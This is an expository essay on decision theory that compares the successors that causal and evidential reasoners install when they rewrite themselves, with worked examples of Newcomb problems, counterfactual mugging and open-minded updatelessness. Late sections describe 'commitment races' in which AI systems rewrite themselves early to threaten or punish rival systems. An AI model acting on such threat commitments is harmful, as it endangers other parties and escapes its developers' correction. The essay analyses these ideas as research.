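Finnveden's case does not refute the theorem, but it shows how much the fairness assumption excludes. Nobody in the case rewards or punishes a way of thinking, and the money each side receives depends only on who pays. The assumption still fails, because of what Alice believes her actions are evidence for. Formal fairness therefore constrains the agent's prior as well as its surroundings.

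The objection applies only if the agent makes two separate decisions. If a UDT 1.1 agent worked out its policy once and afterwards only looked up the entries, it would have made a single decision, with a single set of correlations. But Demski and colleagues consider such an agent unrealistic. Updateless CDT also avoids the objection. When Alice scores policies by their causal effects, the chance that Bob's agent pays is the same in both calculations, so she has no reason to distrust her later self. The drawback is that neither she nor her later self would pay.

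Demski replied that stability results always depend on assumptions, so one should ask under what conditions a theory is stable rather than whether it is. Excluding Finnveden's case would require assuming that an act has the same correlations as an earlier act of self-modification that enforces it. He agreed that this is a big assumption, but the sort he would expect a defence of UDT to need. In his view, installing a choice in advance and making it later differ only in what Yudkowsky calls the "ritual of cognition", the way an agent arrives at its behaviour, and proving stability requires setting such differences aside.

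*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, part of a series that develops a variant of UDT, makes a similar assumption when it argues for leaving choices until later. Suppose two acts each look worth $5 now, but the agent will soon learn which is worth $10 and which is worth nothing. Choosing now is worth $5, while waiting is worth $10. In general, waiting is at least as good as choosing now if the agent values settling on an act now no more than it expects its later self to value that act. The post calls this condition its "most critical and dubious assumption". It fails in Alice's case because refusing is worth $5 to her if she settles on it now, but her later self would value it at about nothing.

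The post says it can also fail when an opponent can see commitments the agent makes now but can't predict what the agent will choose later. Suppose Omega rewards only agents whose code already forces them to pay. An updateless agent that would have paid anyway gets no reward unless it rewrites itself to force the payment, so it does. The payoffs here depend on whether the choice was built into the code beforehand or made later, so the problem is also unfair in the usual sense.

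Finnveden accepted that Demski's assumption would probably defeat his counterexample, but he would not want to rely on it in practice. He asked whether a human's decision to program an early AI to take some action correlates with the same other decisions as the choice the resulting superintelligence makes a thousand years later on a planet-sized computer. He would expect the human's decision to correlate mostly with those of other humans and evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences.

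A difference in correlation does not always matter. With Alice and Bob's payoffs, paying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of being paid by more than 0.1. If it raises that chance by 0.2 for the parent and 0.9 for its successor, both want to pay, so the parent has no reason to intervene. The parent intervenes only if one increase is above 0.1 and the other is below it. This could easily happen in Finnveden's example, because the human and the machine are correlated with different groups.

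Demski answered that if UDT without the assumption still chose its successor sensibly, he would count that as a success. He thought it quite plausible that UDT needs a more general form that is stable under weaker assumptions, but he expected his own generalisation to need an assumption that excludes Finnveden's case.

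## Where the successors agree and where they part

The successors of CDT and EDT both carry out a plan that the parent judged best in advance, and so does an updateless agent. This suggests that they may all be one procedure, reached by different routes. The argument for a common endpoint has three premises:

1. A causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner both gain by committing themselves to a policy.
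2. For problems that begin after the rewrite, both rank the same policy highest.
3. All the problems that matter begin after the rewrite.

If all three are true, the two reasoners install successors that behave alike on every problem that matters.

### What commitment is worth

The first premise is the safest. For the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, MacDermott and colleagues calculate that an agent following either theory wins $11,000 on average if it cannot bind itself. If it binds itself to leave the $1,000 whenever it sees a full second box, the average rises to $990,010. The last $10 comes from the one case in a hundred where the second box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000. The commitment is therefore worth $979,010 under both theories.

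Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes Parfit's Hitchhiker, a case with a more ordinary predictor. A traveller is dying in the desert. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies offers a lift in return for an unenforceable promise to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, a traveller who follows CDT or EDT has no reason to pay. The driver foresees this and drives off. If the traveller values survival at $1,000,000 and the driver is never wrong, the ability to make a binding promise is worth $999,000 under both theories.

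An agent gains nothing by committing itself unless it expects problems in which commitment helps. Evidential and causal reasoners may also gain on different problems, since only the evidential reasoner needs protection from Evidential Blackmail and only the causal reasoner needs a commitment in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Even if both would gain by giving up their theories, they could commit themselves to different policies.

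### When the two rankings coincide

To test the second premise, let h stand for a full description of everything that the rewriting cannot affect. This includes forecasts that a predictor has already made, programs already running on other machines, and facts about the agent itself. Let E(U | π, h) be the expected utility of running policy π when the rest of the world is as h describes. The two parents then value installing π as follows:

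Causal parent: Σ P(h) · E(U | π, h)

Evidential parent: Σ P(h | install π) · E(U | π, h)

The evidential value exceeds the causal one by

Σ [P(h | install π) − P(h)] · E(U | π, h)

This difference is zero for every policy if the parent's choice of policy is no evidence about h. Suppose a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time will scan the agent after the rewrite. Its forecast is an effect of the rewrite and not part of h, so both parents value one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. If the predictor instead made its forecast before the rewrite, the forecast is part of h, and only the evidential parent changes its probability that the box is full according to which policy it installs.

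The second premise is therefore false if "begin after the rewrite" refers to dates, but true if it means that the rewriting is no evidence about anything relevant that it can't affect. In Finnveden's case, Alice and Bob each deploy an agent, and the agents then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Suppose Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to deploy an agent that cooperates with agents like itself if Alice does. If Alice is an evidential reasoner, she expects to gain 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 by deploying one, whereas if she is a causal reasoner, she expects to lose $1, because she can't affect what Bob deploys. She would therefore install different successors in the two cases, even though the whole game takes place after both deployments.

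If the second premise is read in the sense that makes it true, the third must be stronger. It then requires that nothing correlated with the rewrite ever matters unless the rewrite causes it. An artificial agent is unlikely to meet this condition. MacDermott and colleagues point out that others can copy or inspect an AI system's source code or weights, and much of this may happen before the system can rewrite itself.

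Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict its move with 90 per cent accuracy. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict cooperation, and the payoffs are those of the copy dilemma. If they will examine the agent after its rewrite, the causal and evidential parents both value cooperation at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defection at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so both install cooperation. If the programmers have already made their prediction from the original code, and foresaw the rewrite, the evidential parent's figures stay the same and it still installs cooperation. The causal parent now takes the prediction as fixed, so it expects defection to yield 1 more whatever the programmers predicted, and installs defection.

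### Verdicts before and after the rewrite

The table compares the two successors with the version of FDT that selects a whole policy. The assumptions are that an early predictor foresaw the rewrite, that a copy made early has the same chance as the original to rewrite itself, and that neither knows which of the two it is. Each agent cares only about its own payoff and is sure that it is not a simulation.

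| Problem | Successor of CDT | Successor of EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan after the rewrite | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan before the rewrite | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Copy dilemma, copying after the rewrite | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Copy dilemma, copying before the rewrite | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Counterfactual mugging, parent has already seen heads | refuse | refuse | pay |

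With an early scan, the causal parent installs two-boxing to get the extra $1,000, while the evidential parent installs one-boxing because doing so is evidence of a full box. An FDT agent also one-boxes, but it does so because the predictor modelled its decision function. When the agent supposes that this function has a different output, it also supposes a different forecast.

Whether the EDT agent's successor takes one box or two depends on whether the predictor foresaw the rewrite. If the predictor had looked only at how the original agent would choose, it would have expected one-boxing and filled the box, whatever successor the agent later installed. The agent could then install a two-boxing successor and expect about $1,001,000. This problem is unfair in the sense used here, because an agent that had always been a two-boxer would behave the same way but find the box empty.

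If the copy is made before the rewrite, the causal parent can change only one of the two machines, so it installs a successor that defects. The evidential parent installs one that cooperates, because it treats its own rewrite as conclusive evidence of what the other machine installs. An FDT agent cooperates for the same reason it does in the original dilemma.

In the last row, both successors refuse to pay, while FDT pays. Both parents already know that the coin landed heads, so a policy of paying would only lose them $10. The FDT agent still judges by the probabilities it had before it saw the coin. If Omega has not yet tossed the coin or studied the agent when the parents rewrite themselves, all three pay.

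Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* describes a similar contrast in terms of which problems are fair to a theory. In a problem that is fair to an updateless theory, payoffs may depend on what the agent would do given any observation. Fairness to an updateful version of timeless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, is narrower, and payoffs may depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually receives. The two successors are in between, because they take account of what they would have done after observations that were still possible when the parent installed them, but not after observations the parent had already ruled out.

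### A classification by causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues (whose six theories appear in the table at the beginning) find the same split between causal and evidential theories without discussing rewriting. They use "mechanised" causal graphs. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. A mechanised graph also has a node for each variable's mechanism, which fixes how the variable responds to its influences. The mechanism of the agent's decision is its policy. An updateful theory evaluates the decision node and takes the agent's observations as given, while an updateless theory evaluates the policy node without taking them as given. Either kind of theory conditions on its node or intervenes on it.

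By this method, updateless CDT and updateless EDT both one-box in Newcomb's problem, but against an exact copy, updateless CDT defects and updateless EDT cooperates. CDT's successor does the same as updateless CDT when the scan is late and the copying is early. Updateless CDT one-boxes because the graph of Newcomb's problem has an arrow from the agent's policy to the mechanism behind the prediction, so changing the policy changes the prediction. It defects against a copy because, in the graph of that dilemma, both players already have the same source code and each machine compiles it into a policy, so an intervention on one player's policy changes what the code compiles to only in that player's machine.

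Updateless CDT's recommendation depends on where in the causal order one takes the policy to be set. If the predictor had read the source code before the intervention, the policy would have no causal effect on the prediction, and updateless CDT would two-box. If somebody made the copy from the policy after the intervention, updateless CDT would cooperate. For a successor, the policy is set at the rewrite.

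MacDermott and colleagues also consider an intervention that changes how the source code compiles everywhere. The copy's policy then changes with the agent's, and the result is FDT. They propose no experiment for this reading, but they describe how to get data for the other two. For CDT, one would assign policies to similar agents at random, from outside the system, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. For EDT, one would observe what similar agents do and how they fare.

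Suppose a predictor scans agents before they rewrite themselves. If the agents chose their own rewrites, most one-boxers would find a full box. If they were instead assigned policies at random after the scan, one-boxers would find a full box no more often than two-boxers. The causal parent evaluates its own rewrite as if it were one of these random assignments, while the evidential parent treats it as a typical choice by an agent like itself.

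MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. In their view, the two seem to recommend different acts only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. That problem assumes that people with the lesion smoke more often than others. But if everybody followed EDT, nobody would choose to smoke, and the correlation that was supposed to deter them would vanish.

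### Robots that do not know what they want

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski tries to build a version of the problem without this fault. ("Steelman" is forum slang for the strongest form of an argument.) His agents are robots with two parts, one that holds beliefs and one that combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to choose an act. A robot doesn't know which utility function it has and can't observe its own calculations, which rules out the tickle defence.

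Half of the robots love smoking and gain 10 from it, while the rest lose 1 if they smoke, the cost of buying something to smoke. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. Every robot counts its own destruction as a loss of 100. The robots know all this but cannot see the list. Each robot also very occasionally acts at random, so every act has some probability.

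A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes, because smoking is worth 10 more to it whatever its chance of being on the list. A smoke-lover that follows EDT has to consider what smoking would reveal. Let s be the share of smoke-lovers among the robots that smoke. Almost all robots abstain, so about half of the abstainers are smoke-lovers, and the values are

Smoke: 10 − 100s

Abstain: about −50

If smoke-lovers smoked freely, s would be close to 1 and smoking would look disastrous. If they smoked only at random, s would be one half and smoking would look better by 10. They settle where the two values are equal, at s = 0.6. A smoke-lover produces that share by smoking only one and a half times as often as it would by random action alone. Nearly all smoke-lovers therefore give up 10 to avoid bad news about a list they cannot change.

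Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the evidential robot, because installing a policy of smoking is as much a sign of loving smoking as smoking itself is. In the notation above, h includes the robot's own type, and the choice of policy is evidence about that type. Demski sees no standpoint with less information that an updateless agent could usefully go back to. A causal parent would install a policy of smoking and an evidential parent mostly would not, even though there is no predictor or copy and the hunter may set out long after the rewrite.

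One commenter suggested that all the evidential robots could switch to CDT by installing a program that consults the robot's real utility function when it acts. If both types did this, the switch would reveal nothing about a robot's type. Someone objected in reply that a robot with no taste for smoking would not want to install such a program. The robot doesn't know its own type, so it expects that the program might smoke, which is a waste by the utility function it is using to choose. It would prefer to write that utility function directly into the program, but doing so would reveal its type.

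Another commenter changed the payoffs to produce a case in which CDT does badly. The robots are now indifferent to being destroyed. A smoke-lover values smoking at 10 if the hunter is about to destroy it, and at −90 if it will survive, because smoking makes it violently ill afterwards. The other robots value smoking at −100 in either case. Abstaining is worth nothing to anyone. A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives each type a probability of one half, so it values smoking at

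½ × 10 + ½ × (−90) = −40

and abstains. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke. If it smokes, then, it is a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it, so smoking is worth 10. It smokes, and since it really is a smoke-lover, it ends up 10 better off than the causal robot.

A defender of CDT answered with a story with almost the same payoffs. A magic sword brings 10 to a good person who takes it and torments an evil one for life. Nobody knows for certain whether they are good or evil. By a good person's own values, taking the sword is worth 10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil. CDT recommends taking it only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that they are good, which seems sensible. Somebody who notices a warm feeling at the thought of taking the sword has better evidence about which they are, but the robots can't notice such feelings.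 On this view, the evidential robot smokes for a reason it should not have had access to.

The commenter who had changed the payoffs blamed the way these robots calculate. A smoke-lover assigns some probability to being the other type, but still uses a smoke-lover's utilities to value the outcome in that case. If it used the other type's utilities there instead, its action would no longer give it evidence about its utility function, and the problem would not resemble Newcomb's.

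Demski tried to repair the reasoning instead. He proposed comparing each act with its alternative, while keeping the beliefs that go with the act, and choosing the act with the larger gain. In his original case, this makes a smoke-lover smoke, since smoking gains 10 and abstaining loses 10. In the commenter's case, smoking still gains 10, but abstaining gains 90 − 100r, where r is the probability that an abstainer is a smoke-lover. If r is one half, abstaining gains 40, so the robot abstains. Demski accepted that his rule achieved less than he had thought.

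The example thus gives no clear reason to prefer either the causal or the evidential successor, but it does show that the two can differ over facts about the agent itself. Demski concedes that an agent that doesn't know its own utility function is badly designed, though he thinks this may resemble human ignorance of our own values. In the same discussion, a commenter tried to produce a disagreement using a better-designed agent, which could try a risky mission at once or first calculate its chance of success. The commenter claimed that EDT would have the agent sometimes try without calculating, because agents that try have usually calculated a high chance. But an EDT agent also conditions on knowing that it has made no calculation, and the commenter withdrew the example.

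Better self-knowledge might remove the disagreement. One commenter claims that updateless CDT and updateless EDT are the same for an agent that can see its own internal state just before it decides, because its choice would then tell it nothing new about whatever shaped that state. If this is right, an evidential parent that knew exactly what an early predictor had seen would learn nothing about the box from its own rewrite, and would make its successor two-box, as the causal parent does. A reply called the claim plausible but not obvious, because nobody has a good account of causal graphs for logical facts. This matters for exact copies, because two identical machines can each know their complete starting state and still not know what they will compute from it, and what one computes remains evidence of what the other will.

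### Why further rewriting does not remove the difference

If the two successors went on rewriting themselves, one might expect them to meet eventually. They don't, as long as each continues to use its parent's ranking of policies. Let V(π) be the value that the parent gave to installing π at the time of the rewrite, and let π* be the policy it ranked highest. Later, on observing x, the successor considers installing some other procedure. Let m be the policy of following π* until x and then making this change, and let e be the effective policy of m, which has the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If the problem is fair, m and e have the same value. The parent could have installed e and ranked π* at least as high. Therefore

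V(m) = V(e) ≤ V(π*)

and the successor does not prefer the change. Nothing in this argument depends on whether the parent calculated V by conditioning or by intervening, so the successors of CDT and EDT are both fixed points in the weak sense. A successor may still switch to a procedure that ties with its own. But m includes everything that follows the switch, further rewrites among them, so the whole chain must still score as high as π* by the original parent's ranking.

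Suppose both parents gave a one in ten chance to an early scan in Newcomb's problem when they rewrote themselves, and their successors can find out when the scan took place. For every later member of the causal line, the policy of two-boxing after an early scan is worth 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 more than always taking one box, while for every member of the evidential line it is worth 0.1 × ($990,000 − $11,000) = $97,900 less. Members of each line would therefore pay to avoid being turned into members of the other, however many times they rewrite themselves.

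The derivation needs several conditions besides fairness. The successor must keep its parent's probabilities, utilities and reading of "if". An evidential agent's successors must therefore keep judging policies by what the parent's installation was evidence for. A successor that conditioned on its own choices instead could want to bind its later self, as Finnveden's Alice would. There must also be a best policy, since in a case like Satan's apple every successor could be improved a little. Later members of the line must not gain options that the parent lacked, because a new option may be better than π*. Demski and colleagues accordingly define trust between an agent and its later self relative to a particular set of possible modifications.

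Similar conditions appear in work on whether an agent would change its own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Everitt, Filan and colleagues needed three assumptions to show that it would not. The agent must judge future scenarios by its present utility function and be able to predict how a modification will affect its later policy, and its reward function must not itself favour modification. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) also assumes that neither the agent's utilities nor its predictions of what it will observe depend on the modifications themselves, which serves much the same purpose as fairness does here. According to the paper, rewriting need not be penalized, because some rewrites are useful, such as one that speeds up a program while leaving its behaviour essentially the same. The derivation above also allows such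 a rewrite if it ties with the current program or if the parent could have made it from the start.

### Fixed points that differ only in their priors

Agents that start with the same decision theory can also end at different fixed points. For example, two updateless agents might want only money and face Omega's usual deal, with $10 to pay on heads and $100 to win on tails. One starts out believing the coin is fair, and the other is 95 per cent sure of heads. They value the two policies as follows.

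| Policy | Prior probability of heads 0.5 | Prior probability of heads 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | $45 | −$4.50 |
| Refuse on heads | $0 | $0 |

The first agent pays and the second refuses. The first would pay up to $45 to avoid being rewritten to follow the second's policy, and the second would pay up to $4.50 to avoid being rewritten to follow the first's. Both are therefore fixed points, and they behave differently on a problem that both expect to meet.

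In ordinary betting on a long series of coin tosses, their different priors would matter less and less, because the best policy under either prior is to follow the observed frequencies. This holds provided that neither agent ruled out the coin's true bias from the start. In the mugging, however, each agent judges the deal by its prior even after the coin has landed. If Omega's reward doesn't depend on what the agent has since learned, later evidence doesn't make them agree.

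The same thing can happen to causal and evidential reasoners, because each successor inherits its parent's beliefs at the time of the rewrite. If two causal reasoners held these two opinions about a coin before Omega had tossed it or studied either of them, one would install a policy of paying and the other a policy of refusing. But a causal and an evidential reasoner who both thought the coin was fair would both install a policy of paying.

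## How the moment of modification shapes the endpoint

The two causal reasoners who disagree about Omega's coin could be the same reasoner on different days. Its theory and aims stay the same, but it learns something in between, and the beliefs it holds when it rewrites itself become its successor's prior.

By the earlier calculation, a policy of paying Omega is worth $100 − $110h, where h is the probability of heads. This is positive when h is below 10/11. Suppose Omega will not study the agent or toss the coin until Wednesday. An agent that rewrites itself on Monday, when it thinks the coin is fair, values paying at $45 and makes itself pay. If it waits until Tuesday, and learns by then that the coin lands heads 95 per cent of the time, it values paying at −$4.50 and makes itself refuse from then on. This happens under both CDT and EDT, so the difference between the two endpoints comes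 entirely from the day of the rewrite.

### When early commitment allows for later news

The Monday reasoner may know that news is coming. It can then install a policy that prescribes paying after one report and refusing after another. Suppose that on Monday it thinks the coin equally likely to favour heads or tails, by 95 to 5 in either case, and expects to find out which on Tuesday. Whether it wants its successor to use the report depends on how Omega decides on the reward. As in the version by Demski and colleagues with demonstration tosses, Omega may consider only what the agent would do after the report it actually received. Or Omega may give the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, averaged over both possible reports. On Monday the policies are worth

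| Policy | Omega considers the actual report | Omega averages over both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either report | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| Pay only if the coin favours tails | $47.25 | $24.75 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |

If Omega considers the actual report, the Monday parent installs the second policy. Its successor refuses after hearing that the coin favours heads, as a Tuesday parent would, so the day of the rewrite doesn't matter.

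If Omega averages, the Monday parent installs the first policy and its successor always pays. A Tuesday parent that has heard the coin favours heads refuses to pay. Paying would cost it 0.95 × $10 = $9.50 on average. It would also raise the chance of a reward after tails by one half, but tails now has a probability of only 0.05, so this is worth just 0.05 × ½ × $100 = $2.50. A reasoner that always waits for the report follows the second policy, and on Monday it can foresee that waiting will cost it $20.25.

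The Monday parent doesn't lose by acting early in either case, because its policy can include any use of Tuesday's report that it would want. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He writes that when an updateless agent learns something, it reacts as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to remain ignorant of anything.

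A policy the past self wanted can still look strange later. Demski imagines that Omega tosses one coin and then returns every week from then on. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks for $100 each week. If it landed heads, Omega pays $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, each week of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so a parent that rewrites itself then installs a policy of paying every week. If the coin lands tails, its successor has paid $10,400 after two years and keeps paying. A parent that rewrites itself just after seeing tails never pays.

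### Gains for the agent and gains for its other possible selves

Some commitments depend less on the odds. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski contrasts counterfactual mugging with Agent Simulates Predictor, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can work out what it forecast. An agent that uses this knowledge takes both boxes, since the forecast is already settled. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can foresee this choice by a short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent had settled on one-boxing before it studied the predictor, the predictor could have foreseen that just as easily and would have put in the million.

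Demski calls cases of this kind "all-upside", because the agent that makes the choice is the one that gains. He calls counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". After heads, the agent that pays loses $10, and the gain goes to a version of it that saw tails, which the paying agent no longer believes exists.

A commenter objected that both kinds of gain go to other possible selves. An agent that one-boxes in Agent Simulates Predictor ensures that no version of it faces an empty box, whereas the agent that pays Omega still exists and has lost money. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment replaces some possible outcomes with better ones, while a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble whose value depends on the odds.

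The two kinds of case differ in what a parent must avoid learning before it rewrites itself. In Agent Simulates Predictor, it must rewrite itself before it works out the predictor's forecast and while the rewrite can still affect that forecast. Until then, parents install one-boxing however likely they think the box is to be full. In the mugging, learning about the coin's bias can change the policy a parent chooses, even if it hasn't yet seen the coin land.

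### Calculation as a kind of observation

An agent also changes its probabilities by thinking. Demski asks how much an agent should know about prime numbers when Omega bases its bet on whether a large number is prime. Suppose Omega picks a 20-digit number at random. If the number is composite, Omega asks for $10. If it is prime, Omega gives $100 to an agent that would have paid. If h is now the probability that the number is composite, paying is still worth $100 − $110h. The table shows how that value changes as a parent does more arithmetic before it installs a fixed answer.

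| What the parent has worked out | Probability of composite | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it treats the two cases as equally likely | 50% | $45.00 |
| How common primes are among 20-digit numbers | 97.8% | −$7.57 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this number | 91.7% | −$0.89 |
| Also that 7 doesn't divide it | 90.3% | $0.62 |

A parent that stops at the first line pays, one that stops at the second or third refuses, and one that also tries dividing by 7 pays. A parent that completes the test and finds that the number is composite refuses, because paying would lose $10. These parents have made the same observations of the outside world and differ only in how long they thought before rewriting themselves.

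One might want the parent to stop after it understands the bet but before it works out the answer, which requires some idea of which calculations are hard. A commenter on Demski's post built a model in which the agent looks for short proofs, Omega looks for longer ones, and settling the bet takes an even longer proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't rule out that a short proof would settle the bet, in which case Omega would know the answer too and might reward everybody. Demski replied that an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims could guess from experience that a problem is hard. The commenter then suggested that the agent should spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor and then hand over to it.

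Scott Garrabrant has argued that updatelessness about calculation can only consist of handing over in this way. An agent that was updateless about mathematics would have to choose its policy without using the results of calculations. But it has to use some, because choosing a policy is itself a calculation. The best it can do is to strictly limit the computing power of the part that chooses. That part uses whatever it can work out within the limit, and treats the result of any harder calculation as an observation that its policy has to cover.

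A policy of this kind assigns an action to each possible result of the harder calculations. Garrabrant points out that a single program can do the same job by carrying out the calculations and then producing the action the policy prescribes. So the limited part is in effect choosing which program to run once it has more computing power. A parent does the same when it chooses a successor. If an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its later self is therefore both the successor and the updateless version of its earlier self. Garrabrant concludes that "updateless X" and "son of X" refer to the same thing for any decision theory X, at least where computing power grows over time.

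The successor can still use what it later works out. If the parent expects an ordinary bet on a distant digit of π, it installs a program that calculates the digit before betting. It binds the program to pay regardless of the result only for a mugging based on that digit.

Garrabrant's identification doesn't bring different theories to the same endpoint, because it leaves open which theory the limited part uses to choose. If that part follows CDT, its successor still ignores any copy of itself that the rewrite can't influence, as Soares and Fallenstein found. The identification also requires "updateless X" to mean an agent that evaluates the choice of a program, as the limited part of Garrabrant's agent does and as Alice did in Finnveden's case. An updateless agent that evaluates each act when the time comes may act differently, as updateless EDT did in that case.

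### How long to think before committing

If a parent could work out the best policy for every possible calculation, it would lose nothing by rewriting itself immediately. A limited parent can't do this, and it faces a dilemma that Wei Dai described in a response to Garrabrant. (Dai had proposed a similar theory, "UDT2", on a mailing list in 2011.) If the parent thinks too little before rewriting itself, its probabilities for mathematical claims may be badly wrong, and it may commit itself to a terrible policy. If it thinks too long, it learns facts it would have done better to be updateless about, and loses in bargaining with other agents.

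The bargaining Dai has in mind needs no communication, because each side can work out what the other would do. If one side works out that the other has already committed to taking most of what is at stake, it can only accept the remainder or fight. Had it committed first, the other side might have had to adapt to it. Each AI developer therefore has a reason to give its system less time to think than would otherwise be best, so that the system commits sooner, other systems learn of its commitment, and it avoids learning of theirs. Dai expects this to produce a damaging arms race, and said he did not know how to avoid it.

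Garrabrant planned to leave the amount of thinking adjustable. He hoped to prove that an agent does well if it thinks for long enough and the problems lie far enough in the future, but he acknowledged that this would not determine how much thinking to choose. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) takes a similar approach. An agent chooses its policy using a logical inductor, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, that has run only briefly. The policy then determines how the agent uses the results of a much longer run. Demski reports that this handles several problems that seemed to require full updatelessness, but he doubts that it offers the kind of insight a real solution would. The stopping point is still arbitrary, and in *Coherent Care* (2026) he still leaves open which mathematical truths a prior should contain.

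Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the pressure more generally. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in to others' threats whenever resisting would be worse. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the other. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so these agents want to do it as soon as possible.

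Whether an agent moves "first" here depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. A system built decades after its rival can still move first if it commits itself before it works out anything about the rival. A system that has absorbed a great deal about other agents in training may already be too late to move first.

If both sides hurry, their commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both solutions are standard proposals for a fair division. Suppose the systems have to divide 100 units of energy, and neither gets anything without an agreement. System A can use all 100 units, but system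 B can use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A gets 66⅔ and B gets 33⅓. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 116⅔ units in total, and each counts the other's demand as bullying.

Kokotajlo argues that the race pushes intelligent systems to commit before they are wise enough. This is his reply to the natural objection that they would see the problem coming and commit to something more sensible. He also answers the objection that costly fights are fairly rare among people, arguing that software can bind itself far more thoroughly by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't make the commitment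 binding.

Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent need not fear information, but he thinks the race remains. An agent must decide in advance whether its later actions should depend on what it learns about others. If they do, it can respond well to an opponent that will not give way, but opponents can also exploit this dependence. No rule can settle the choice independently of the agent's beliefs, so systems with different priors will choose differently and may clash. Greater intelligence might not help, because the problem gets harder as the players get smarter. For example, making a Go program stronger helps it beat humans but not copies of itself. Soto allows that systems' ability to cooperate may improve faster than their ability to cheat, but he sees this as a further assumption.

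### Proposed remedies

Someone replying to Soto proposed that agents should be updateless about observations but always update on their own calculations. Such an agent would pay Omega after an ordinary coin toss, but would refuse if the bet had depended on whether a number was prime and it had shown the number to be composite. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, which removes much of the pressure to commit early. But it gives up the gains from muggings based on mathematics, so if it expected one, it would want to bind itself before doing the calculation. It is therefore not a fixed point. Soto doubted that all other agents would follow this rule, since one that committed before thinking might do well against those that thought first.

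In a 2024 essay, Demski considers letting an agent update on everything after a delay. The agent follows UDT, but its prior includes everything it had observed up to an earlier date, which keeps moving forward. With a delay of a year in the weekly mugging, the agent would pay 52 times and then stop. It would lose $5,200 if the coin landed tails and gain $520,000 if it landed heads. It would give up whatever it could have won in later years, but it would stop paying for an outcome that never happened. An agent that trusted its original prior would want to rewrite itself so that it never updated. Demski answers that a very broad prior may not deserve that trust, and that an agent might be able to recognize this.

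A commitment may also go wrong because the parent failed to think of some possibility at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), examine this using the game of Chicken. Alice faces a predictor that moves first, by swerving or driving straight at her, after foreseeing how she will respond. If the predictor swerves and she drives straight, she gets 0. If it drives straight and she swerves, she gets −1, and a crash gives her −10. An ordinary predictor swerves if it foresees that she will drive straight whatever it does. A "crazy" predictor never swerves. If c is the probability that the predictor is crazy, her two main policies are worth

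Always drive straight: −10c

Swerve if the predictor drives straight: −1

The first policy is better if c is below one tenth. Suppose Alice becomes updateless before she has thought of the possibility of a crazy predictor. She commits to driving straight and expects to get 0. The predictor then drives straight at her, and she realises that it might be crazy.

If she is "closed-minded", she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is "open-minded", she asks what prior she should have had when she committed herself, given the possibilities she can now conceive of, and follows the best policy by that prior. She does not condition on what the predictor has just done. If that prior gives the crazy predictor a probability of one half, driving straight has an expected value of −5, so she swerves and loses only 1.

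The remedy also lets an ordinary predictor exploit Alice. The predictor can foresee that driving straight at her will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it drives straight, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in some problems no policy is both best by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer the policy that is best by the revised prior.

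They also leave open whether an open-minded agent would stay open-minded. It might want to rewrite itself to be closed-minded if it expected to acquire beliefs it does not now endorse, or if other agents found a fixed policy easier to simulate and therefore took it more seriously. In the second case, the race would again push it to stop revising its prior as early as possible.

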